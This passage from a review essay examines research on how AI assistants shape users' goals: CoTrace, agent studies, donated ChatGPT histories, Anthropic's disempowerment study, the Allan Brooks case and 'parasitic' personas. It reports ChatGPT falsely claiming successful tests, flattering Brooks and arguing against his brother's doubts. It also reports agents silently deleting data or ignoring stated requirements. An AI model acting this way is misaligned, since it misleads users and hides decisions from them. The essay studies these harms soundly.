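3. The program finds earlier messages that are similar in meaning to the one that introduced a requirement. A model then scores how strongly each action in them influenced it. An action that deals with the requirement directly scores 4 or 5, one that only prompted it scores 1 to 3, and an unrelated one scores nothing. The model also scores later actions that carry the requirement out.
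4. The program adds up the scores for each speaker in each role.

The last stage uses this formula:

*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*)

Here *r* is a requirement and *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of action *a* on it. The sum covers every action by speaker *p* in role *ρ* (shaping or carrying out). Adding these sums across all requirements gives each speaker's total for the goal.

Suppose a woman's parents are visiting Edinburgh. She asks an assistant for a relaxed one-day plan and says they must not walk more than two kilometres. The assistant drafts a day with the castle at ten, lunch in the Old Town and the botanic garden in the afternoon. It adds that they must enter the castle before half past ten to avoid the queues. When she reads the draft, she realises her parents would be on their feet all afternoon, so she asks for a rest stop after lunch. The assistant adds a café.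 CoTrace might score this invented conversation as follows.

| Requirement | Who introduced it | User, shaping | Assistant, shaping | Assistant, carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at most 2 km | User | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Enter the castle before 10.30 | Assistant | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rest stop after lunch | User | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 12 | 5 | 18 |

The user gets 2 points for the castle requirement because her wish for a relaxed day prompted it. She has 12 of the 17 points for shaping, or 71 per cent.

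The assistant gets 3 of the 8 points in that row because its draft prompted her to ask for the rest stop. But the formula counts those points as carrying out, because the assistant was delivering a plan at the time. The assistant also chose the botanic garden over a museum, but it gets no points for shaping from that choice because neither she nor the assistant made the garden a condition of success.

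### What 638 conversations contain

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 English conversations from a public collection of chats with commercial assistants. Each conversation had at least eight messages and one main topic: 293 were about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. The models that the collection identifies include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the results may not hold for newer models.

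Depending on the type of task, people did 75 to 89 per cent of the work of shaping goals, and models did 96 to 99 per cent of the work of carrying them out. The models' share in shaping goals was very small for overall goals, larger for sub-tasks and largest for individual requirements.

The requirements that models added also varied with the type of work. In data analysis, models eventually introduced more requirements than users did. In technical work, they often added constraints, assumptions about the software environment and correctness checks, all of which users rarely specified. In writing and planning, the models' requirements mostly resembled those users stated.

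As conversations went on, users also stated more and more requirements that the assistant had prompted. One of the researchers sorted a random sample of 30 user-created requirements by what had prompted them. Eighteen followed a draft, a plan or other material from the assistant, as the rest stop did, and only three followed an invitation to continue. The sample is small, but it suggests that people often work out what they want by reacting to a draft. As with the goals people set with the career coach Leon, the draft may have revealed an existing wish or created a new one.

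The models' share of goal-shaping leaves out much of this influence, because delivering a draft counts as carrying out a goal rather than shaping it. The figure of 75 to 89 per cent therefore overstates how independently people arrive at their goals.

### Vague users and hidden decisions

A model may shape a task more when the user leaves more of it open. Kim and colleagues tested this by having Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro play both the user and the assistant in simulations. With ordinary simulated users, the assistant introduced 30.65 per cent of requirements. When the simulated user had instructions to be vague and uncertain, the assistant's share rose to 69.64 per cent. When the user could steer with open questions and invitations to continue, the share was 51.47 per cent.

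In one conversation, the simulated user suggested that two topics in navigation might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant then decided, among other things, that the section must be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

Part of the increase is arithmetic. If a user states seven requirements and the assistant adds three, the assistant's share of the requirements is 30 per cent. If she leaves out five of hers, its share rises to 60 per cent even though it adds nothing more. The percentages don't show how many extra decisions the assistants made. Real people may also react differently from a model that has been told to hedge, for instance by objecting once they see a result they dislike.

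Users may have little chance to object before an assistant acts. In the simulations, assistants fully carried out 35.3 per cent of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. The extra requirements also did not seem to improve the work, since the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

Kim and colleagues also had ten students, all frequent AI users, plan a day trip with a chatbot. The students rated how much they and the chatbot had each contributed, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated the contributions again. On a five-point scale, their ratings of their own part in carrying out the goal fell by an average of 1.8 points, and their ratings of the chatbot's part rose by 0.5.

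The students changed their ratings of the chatbot's part in shaping goals by 1.6 points on average, but some ratings rose and others fell, leaving a net fall of 0.4. Overall, the analysis did not persuade them that the chatbot had set their goals. However, the survey gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of carrying out a goal, so the drop of 1.8 points may include students realising that the chatbot had chosen many of the places they would visit.

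Nine of the ten students said the analysis helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but said she "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another thought the tool understated his contribution because it could not capture the mental work of choosing among the options. The students may have moved their ratings toward the figures the tool displayed, so the changes don't show that their second ratings were more accurate.

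Each student also planned a trip with another student, which gives a rough comparison with human influence. A student's share of the goal-shaping ranged from 7 to 100 per cent with a human partner, and from 36 to 92 per cent with the chatbot, so a human partner can evidently dominate a plan more than the chatbot did. But indirect influence was more common with the chatbot, making up 25.3 per cent of influential remarks, against 14.8 per cent between people. Some students said their human partners questioned their suggestions or checked what they meant, and one said this made them reconsider their original goal.

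### Choices that nobody states

CoTrace is fairly accurate about the items it finds. One of the researchers checked samples of its output and judged 96.6 per cent of the goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels to be valid. The researchers also added random errors to up to 30 per cent of the labels and still found in every run that people did most of the goal-shaping.

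The choice of scoring model affects the results more. GPT-5.2, which did most of the scoring, traced 37 per cent of requirements to the assistant. A much smaller Llama model traced 77 per cent to the assistant, partly because it split the conversations into far more requirements. GPT-5.2's scores are probably more accurate, but the results depend heavily on what a model counts as a requirement.

These checks also provide little evidence about what CoTrace misses. The accuracy figures are the share of extracted items that were valid, so a choice that CoTrace never extracted cannot lower them. CoTrace instructs the scoring model to ignore anything the parties did not state, implementation methods, and one-off decisions. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing at intentions, but it excludes many of the choices an AI can make without mentioning them.

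This omission probably matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and work through a task with less supervision. Kim and colleagues compared the public chats with records of people working with agents. The table gives the share of requirements that the AI introduced.

| Task | Chat assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
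| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but the agents may instead have stated fewer of their decisions. Suppose a spreadsheet of patients has some ages missing. A chat assistant might write that the analysis must exclude those patients, and CoTrace would count a requirement. CoTrace would count nothing if an agent made the same decision by deleting the rows without comment. The two sets of records also came from different users and systems, which could explain some of the gap.

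A simulation by the same researchers supports this explanation. They gave AI systems the same tasks and tools in two settings, but in one, the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool. Assistants contributed directly to 42.9 per cent of requirements with this rule and 24.5 per cent without it. Without the rule, they mostly sent messages to report what they had already done. Some of the increase may be real, because explaining a plan can lead to new proposals and the conversations were longer. But some of it probably comes from decisions the assistants would otherwise have made silently.

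Other tests show that agents often fill gaps without asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. When the questions lacked all the important details, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the set of questions. They asked for clarification in at most 18 per cent. Their reports met far fewer of the criteria for the original questions, but the citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little warning of the problem.

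Wen and colleagues removed the mention of surgery from a question about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and one agent then wrote mainly about people coughing up blood. With vaguer questions, the agents also used more search terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read, which suggests they were drawing on their training. Some loss was unavoidable because the agents never saw the original questions. But if agents fill such gaps from their training in the same way for many users, those users' results could move toward the model's tendencies even if nobody suggests anything to them.

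An agent can also finish a task while breaking a condition that the user forgot to mention. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, using four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0 per cent of runs and kept to its restrictions in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, the agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs but kept to the restrictions in only 4.7 per cent.

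The agents were not disobeying, because they could not have known the missing rules, but they could have asked. Across all the incomplete instructions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering every question the agents asked would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the restrictions were missing.

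Sometimes the AI adds its own preference. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that considered a solution that met the stated requirement, then chose one that did not. The agent made this choice before writing any code, in order to keep a certain error that the task had not asked it to keep. A method that looks only for requirements stated in the conversation could miss such a choice.

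The low figures for agents are therefore weak evidence that agents have little influence on the result. But an agent can make a choice without telling the user and leave the user's goals unchanged. If it deletes the records of patients with missing ages, the researcher may still want an analysis of everyone. Her goals change only if she later learns of the choice and adopts it, or sets further goals based on the result.

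### Three hundred donated ChatGPT histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) examines how people respond to an assistant's suggestions over a longer period, using the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Participants requested their records under European data protection law, then shared them with the researchers for a fee. The collection contains about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. Most of the conversations took place before anyone knew that researchers would read them. Every participant had at least 100 conversations, so the results describe regular users.

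The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. ChatGPT did this and the user went along in 18.3 per cent of turns, while in 24.6 per cent the user did not. The other 57.1 per cent had no such ending, so users went along about 43 per cent of the time when there was one. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched human ones in only 75 per cent of the turns that the researchers checked.

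The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 per cent before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50 per cent later. ChatGPT also made suggestions more often, and conversations that included them became longer, so the rise does not necessarily mean that users became easier to lead. If a user follows a suggestion in one turn out of ten, whatever the conversation's length, the chance of at least one followed suggestion is 27 per cent in a conversation of three turns and 65 per cent in one of ten. Accepting a suggestion also usually prolongs a conversation, so the causes may run both ways.

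Users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in 42.3 per cent of conversations where they treated it as a companion, compared with 25.3 per cent where they treated it as an adviser. In more than half of the adviser conversations, users received suggestions but followed none. People who ask for advice may want an answer to their own question and be less interested in what ChatGPT suggests doing next.

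A user can follow an AI's suggestion without changing her goals. Karnam and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed even when the user only supplied information that ChatGPT had requested. If ChatGPT asks the chemistry teacher how much she can spend on a course and she says £3,000, she is stating a budget she already had. If it offers to put her options in a table and she accepts, only the format of the answer changes. If it offers to compare salaries in biotechnology and she says yes, she may be briefly curious and never mention the subject again. The comparison would matter more if she later required every job on her list to be in biotechnology.

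The count can also miss influence. It covers only what ChatGPT proposes at the end of a reply, but reading a draft can lead a user to add a requirement too. A user may also be affected by a suggestion they ignore, as seems to have happened to some people who accepted none of the biased autocomplete's phrases.

The donated histories could answer some of these questions. Participants had been active for nearly two years on average, long enough to check whether a requirement that ChatGPT introduced was still part of a user's plans six months later. Karnam and colleagues studied how the conversations changed but did not follow individual goals over time.

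### When details become a different overall goal

CoTrace divides goals into parts, drawing on requirements engineering, the practice of working out what a planned system must do. According to Kim and colleagues, Axel van Lamsweerde described how designers break a high-level goal into sub-goals until each can be assigned to a single person or program. Checking whether details added by an assistant have changed the overall goal requires working in the other direction, from the requirements to what they would achieve together.

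An assistant can supply nearly all the details without changing the goal. Suppose the assistant planning the day in Edinburgh adds 16 more requirements, such as step-free entrances, taxis between stops and a quiet table at lunch. It has now introduced 17 of the 19 requirements, or 89 per cent. All 17 help give the woman's parents a relaxed day, which is what she wanted from the start.

A few details can also change the goal completely. Suppose she states ten requirements, including the rest stop at the café, and the assistant adds two: the plan must include the castle, the palace and the royal yacht, and all three visits must use timed tickets. The assistant has introduced only 17 per cent of the requirements, but the timed visits leave no room for a rest. When she notices the conflict, she keeps the tickets and drops the café, because she now wants her parents to see all the famous sights.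 If she had given up the palace to keep the café, her overall goal would have stayed the same.

Small requirements amount to a different overall goal only when a plan that meets them no longer achieves the original aim and the person keeps to them after she sees the conflict. If she never notices the conflict, only the plan has changed.

A count of requirements cannot detect this kind of change, because it gives the tickets no more weight than the quiet table. Researchers could spot a conflict with the person's stated aim by reading the plan, but they would also have to find out what she does about it. For example, someone could tell the chemistry teacher that none of the jobs with a management title ends by five, and see whether she gives up the title or the free evenings.

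## Conversation records and case reports: personal advice and adopted missions

People also ask assistants whether to leave a partner, how to answer an angry brother and whether they are in the wrong. The answers can affect what people value as well as how a task turns out. Large collections of these conversations show how often people leave such judgements to an assistant. In a few very long conversations, someone takes up a mission he had never considered.

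*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were at the University of Toronto, and Douglas was also at the ACS Research Group. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. This study includes unflattering results, and the researchers released their instructions for classifying conversations so that others could apply them to other assistants. But outsiders cannot check the figures against the original conversations.

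### Three kinds of distortion

The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. The researchers use "values" to mean principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to quit her job, a case much like the chemistry teacher's. Claude might give her a false idea of which roles would suit her, which distorts her beliefs. It might lead her to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment she really values, which distorts a value judgement. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her real motives, which distorts her action if she sends it unchanged.

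A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated it from none to severe. The table gives the criteria for the top three levels and roughly how many conversations met them.

| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
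| Mild | The assistant flatters the user or lets a minor error pass (1 in 60) | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say (1 in 70) | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | The assistant endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information (1 in 245) | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
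| Severe | The assistant confirms delusions or makes things up (1 in 1,300) | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it (1 in 2,100) | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

The criteria for beliefs describe what the assistant does, while those for value judgements and actions mostly describe how much the user delegates to it. Someone who asks Claude about every decision could get a severe rating for actions even if Claude's advice fits her values perfectly. The researchers make a similar point about doctors, who have great power over a patient's treatment but may use it just as the patient would wish. The figures for value judgements and actions therefore measure how often Claude's tendencies could have replaced the user's own values, not how often they did.

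### How reliable the rates are

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. When the researchers compared the models with human raters, they found that Haiku had kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations and that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

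Because severe cases are rare, misrating even a small share of moderate cases as severe can greatly inflate the severe count. In a million conversations, about 4,100 had moderate potential to distort beliefs and 770 had severe potential. If Opus had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, the severe count would have risen by about half. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates, and the severe rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

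Even at a rate of about 0.076%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The number of people involved may be lower, because someone in a crisis may have many such conversations in one week.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although a chart on Anthropic's website shows about 9.5 per cent. The rate was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Rates were also higher among users who showed signs of distress, emotional attachment to Claude or dependence on it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

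### People who ask for a verdict

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 described what happened in each one, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers found that these summaries did not always match the transcripts, so the summaries are better evidence of recurring patterns than of details.

In the value-judgement groups, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer. Claude called partners and relatives toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side, and told users what they deserved. Anthropic concludes that these users were not passively manipulated, because they gave up their judgement and Claude went along with it. That describes how the exchanges began, but a user who asks for a verdict doesn't choose the standards Claude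 uses to reach it, and so may still adopt values that came from the model.

One group of conversations, about spending, dating, careers and personal habits, comes close to recording a change in users' goals. Claude told users what they should and must do, and users often adopted its moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. These commitments could well become sub-goals, but the summary does not show whether anyone kept them after the conversation.

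A group of conversations about marital conflict shows how an assistant can weaken a user's second thoughts. When users corrected Claude's picture of their spouse or said they had mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising abuse. It may sometimes have been right, since people in abusive marriages do minimise what happens to them. But if Claude treats corrections as evidence for its own view, users can do little to limit its influence by correcting it.

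Claude may also favour particular outcomes. Phrases such as "you deserve better" and "block them" recur in the summaries, which could mean that it tends to encourage people to leave. However, these groups contain only conversations rated moderate or severe, so they would include Claude's firmest verdicts even if it had no such tendency overall.

The most common pattern for actions was complete scripting. Some users asked Claude what to write before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to, and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. But the category also includes about 50 conversations in which users asked for finished news articles for social media, and these conversations are little evidence that anyone's aims had changed.

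### Regret, and changes that leave no trace

The researchers also looked for actualised distortion, meaning signs in the transcript that a distortion had taken place. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no signs of distorted value judgements.

Users with distorted beliefs had accepted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and some had then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of them still believed the theories. Users with distorted actions had typically sent a message that Claude wrote or coached them to write, then came back to say they regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Their regret is evidence that they still held their own values, because they were judging the message by those values.

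A change in values is much harder to find in a single transcript. Suppose the teacher asks Claude whether it is selfish to want her evenings free, and Claude replies that someone with her talent owes it to herself to aim higher. She thanks it and starts looking at management jobs. If her values have changed, she has no reason to regret the decision, because she now judges it by her new values. If she does regret it a year later, she is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so. The study examined each conversation separately, so it would also have missed any earlier one in which she said that free evenings mattered most.

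The researchers found no actualised value-judgement distortion in the December sample, but they seem to have found some elsewhere in the study. They applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they report the ratings of conversations with this distortion. The December result is weak evidence that Claude doesn't change people's values, though it does suggest that users rarely say in the same conversation that Claude has changed theirs.

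### What users approve of

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgement or action had actually been distorted. The method partly explains this result, because expressions of regret counted as signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average, so a company that relied on ratings would not detect these cases.

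Training a model on approval ratings can make it flatter people, and might also make it take over their decisions. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a reply could be disempowering, and kept the 360 most likely to lead to such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these replies, and compared the results. If the preference model rewarded disempowerment, choosing from more replies should have produced more of it.

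Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate. The preference model had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so it did not just reproduce raw user ratings, but it gave little protection. However, the model that judged the replies was unreliable. It sometimes classified the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Its favourable classifications may therefore have depended more on polite wording about the user's autonomy than on real differences in influence.

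The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took months, and a new model alone would have caused a more sudden change. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the share rose within those subjects too.

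The increase may come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that of every 1,000 rated conversations, 500 are complaints about simple errors and 30 (3 per cent) have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the same 30 conversations make up 4 per cent of the 750 that remain. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so if the increase is real, growing sycophancy is probably not the whole cause.

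### Allan Brooks and the broken codes

A single long conversation can show in much more detail where an aim came from. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) reconstructs how Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, came to believe he had to save the world's computer systems. Brooks gave the New York Times reporters his full ChatGPT history. According to their article, which DT Next republished, he wrote 90,000 words in three weeks and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dated messages from the chat.

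| Date in 2025 | Aim | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Understand the number pi | Brooks, after watching a video with his son |
| 6 May | Develop a mathematics in which numbers change over time | Brooks had the idea; ChatGPT praised it and proposed a manifesto |
| By 8 May | Solve a famous packing problem and patent the method | ChatGPT |
| From 8 May | Apply the theory to cryptography | ChatGPT, after Brooks asked what else the theory could do |
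| By 15 May | Warn security agencies that their codes are broken | ChatGPT |
| Late May | Decode radio signals from space and tell astronomers | ChatGPT proposed the method and the people to contact |

ChatGPT supplied most of the aims built on Brooks's original idea. It also falsely claimed to have successfully run tests that confirmed the theory. Once Brooks believed that anyone could break the codes protecting banks and governments, he had a reason to warn people. ChatGPT told him to do so, drafted the messages and suggested that he call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others.

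Brooks could therefore adopt the mission without changing his most basic aims. Someone who has always wanted to prevent disasters will try to prevent one he believes is coming. When Brooks stopped believing the theory, he dropped the mission the same day. The conversation may also have drawn on an older wish. Brooks told ChatGPT that he had always felt destined for something greater, and he and his friends had long joked that he would strike it rich.

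Brooks had plenty of second thoughts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but each time he was asking the system whose claims he doubted. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT gave reasons why the brother was wrong and offered to write a simpler version of the story for him. Several friends' excitement about the discovery encouraged Brooks further.

Brooks's belief weakened because the experts he contacted did not reply. On 24 May, he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's assistant, as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero. He spent half an hour copying each assistant's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the results were false.

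Gemini probably helped because the question was neutral and did not follow three weeks of conversation. It does not seem to have been a better judge than ChatGPT. Milton reports that when Brooks had consulted Gemini earlier, with more leading questions, it replied that the theory would put him on a level almost without precedent if it worked. Hill and Freedman also gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. The equivalent for the teacher would be to describe her plan from the beginning to a different assistant, without saying that she hopes it will work.

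The transcript is good evidence of who proposed what, but much weaker evidence of why Brooks believed it. Adler, who analysed the full log (Fortune, 2025), ran automated checks on one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 per cent. But Brooks was also sleeping badly and using cannabis. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

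No one knows what he would have done without ChatGPT, either. It seems unlikely that he would have called Canada's cyber security centre on his own. He might still have had an episode that spring and fixated on something else, or he might have read about pi and taken it no further.

The episode did lead to one lasting change in his goals, though it went directly against what ChatGPT had encouraged. At the end of 2025, he left his job to work full time for the Human Line, a group that supports people with similar experiences and campaigns for safer chatbots. He has also sued OpenAI.

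### How many people this happens to

Other people have reported similar missions. Milton describes Joe Alary, who set out to build a caring digital assistant and came to believe, with his chatbot's encouragement, that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He spent more than $25,000 on equipment, and stopped believing this after programmers he had hired found nothing usable in his files. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James believed he had to rescue his chatbot, and still believed it when he came across Brooks's story.

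Clinicians have begun to collect such cases, often from the press. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues include Brooks as their fourth case. Another of their cases is a man named Taylor, whose violent intentions ChatGPT encouraged and whose death they describe as suicide by police. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) argues that chatbots built for engagement often validate the thoughts of vulnerable users. These clinicians have expertise in psychosis, but they do not add independent cases when they rely on press reports. Brooks appears in at least five articles, so counting articles would overstate the number of cases.

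These reports can't show how common such experiences are. Columbia Magazine says that news outlets have described dozens of cases, and the Human Line had more than 200 members by January 2026, while ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Many people who had such an experience have probably never told a journalist. Journalists also don't usually write about people who ask a chatbot about a homemade theory and lose interest the next day, so the reports don't show how many people tried this without being carried away.

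The cases also look more alike in the reports than they are, because people join the Human Line after recognising their own story in someone else's. Even so, the pattern also appears outside ChatGPT and among people who don't seek publicity. *Who's in Charge?* includes a group of conversations in which users claimed to have solved famous problems in physics and mathematics, and grew more confident as Claude endorsed their claims.

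### Working on behalf of a persona

The cases that look most like drift involve people who began to promote the AI itself. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez (2025) looked by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. In the typical case, someone reports that an AI has "awakened", meaning that the model has taken on a persona, a consistent character with its own name and manner. Most cases began with GPT-4o in spring 2025.

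The user then posts less about earlier interests and starts a project. Some users share prompts that produce similar personas in other people's chats. Others save instructions for restoring their own persona, found online communities, publish manifestos or campaign for AI rights. Lopez thinks most of them were not the kind of person to start such a project. She calls many of the relationships parasitic because the persona reinforces false beliefs and the user helps the persona spread. She says others are harmless or even good for the user.

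People with very different backgrounds ended up writing about the same few subjects, especially spirals, recursion and machine consciousness, as we would expect if they were drifting toward a model's tendencies. Lopez believes the themes mostly arose independently. One reason she gives is that some users were upset to find that other people had posted what they thought were their own insights. She also suspects a link with the mystical themes that observers had already reported in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

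Copying between people could produce the same result. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a prompt written to elicit such a persona. She tried several of these prompts, and about half worked. She also recognized the pattern by its unusual vocabulary and symbols, so she was more likely to find accounts that resembled each other.

One commenter on the post objected that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour without parasites, since someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and in danger will naturally try to help it. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the personas had also inflated people's sense of their own importance. Both explanations are compatible with drift, since a model can redirect someone's efforts by giving her a false belief. But if the commenter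 is right, the users' underlying wish to help others may not have changed, as with Brooks. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that the talk of parasites has so far been mainly descriptive and asks what the idea would predict.

Lopez noticed that the activity declined in August 2025, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it restored a few days later after protests. Many users began to return to their earlier subjects, which suggests that their new aims depended partly on continued contact with the model. But posts are a poor record of those aims. By that summer, some accounts consisted almost entirely of AI-written text that users had pasted in. The shared themes in those posts are strong evidence of what the model tends to write, but the only evidence of what the users wanted is that they kept posting them.

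## Repeated use and whole populations: do people move toward the model?

The Reddit users who took up spirals and recursion may have moved toward something the model tends to produce, or they may have copied one another. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether the model has consistent tendencies. They also need to follow people through repeated conversations and compare many users of the same model.

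### Whether a model has tendencies to drift toward

The best-known evidence that models have such tendencies comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), chosen so that this formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

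P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. When one set of utilities also predicts choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are consistent.

The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences, choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

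Other researchers think some of this consistency comes from the way the questions were asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings do not replicate when models are allowed to say they are indifferent. They also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forced choices between two options are sensitive to framing and generalise poorly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which how consistent a model's values appeared depended strongly on how the questions were asked.

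A model with real preferences should also be no less likely to choose an option after it improves. If it would rather fund a village clinic than a library, it should still choose the clinic once the clinic has better doctors. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. They counted how often a model's chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 per cent of cases, or 58.6 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. A single small dip counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that the preferences are random. But the smaller model's higher scores count against the idea that larger models simply have more coherent values.

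For an assistant, the most relevant question is whether its tendencies stay the same across tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked the same questions with no task attached and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of preference between categories held, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model valued ten of one thing the same as one of another in a school essay, a typical change would turn that ten into about four or about 25 in a Reddit post.

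Rewording the question had far less effect than changing the task, so these changes were not random noise. In another part of the study, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Relative to its own average, every model ranked countries of the Global South, such as Kenya and Peru, higher when writing a video script and lower when given no task. A researcher who measures a model's tendencies by asking questions without a task could therefore look for drift in the wrong direction.

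Even a steady preference may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices and found that the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told each model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges, who were also language models, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time.

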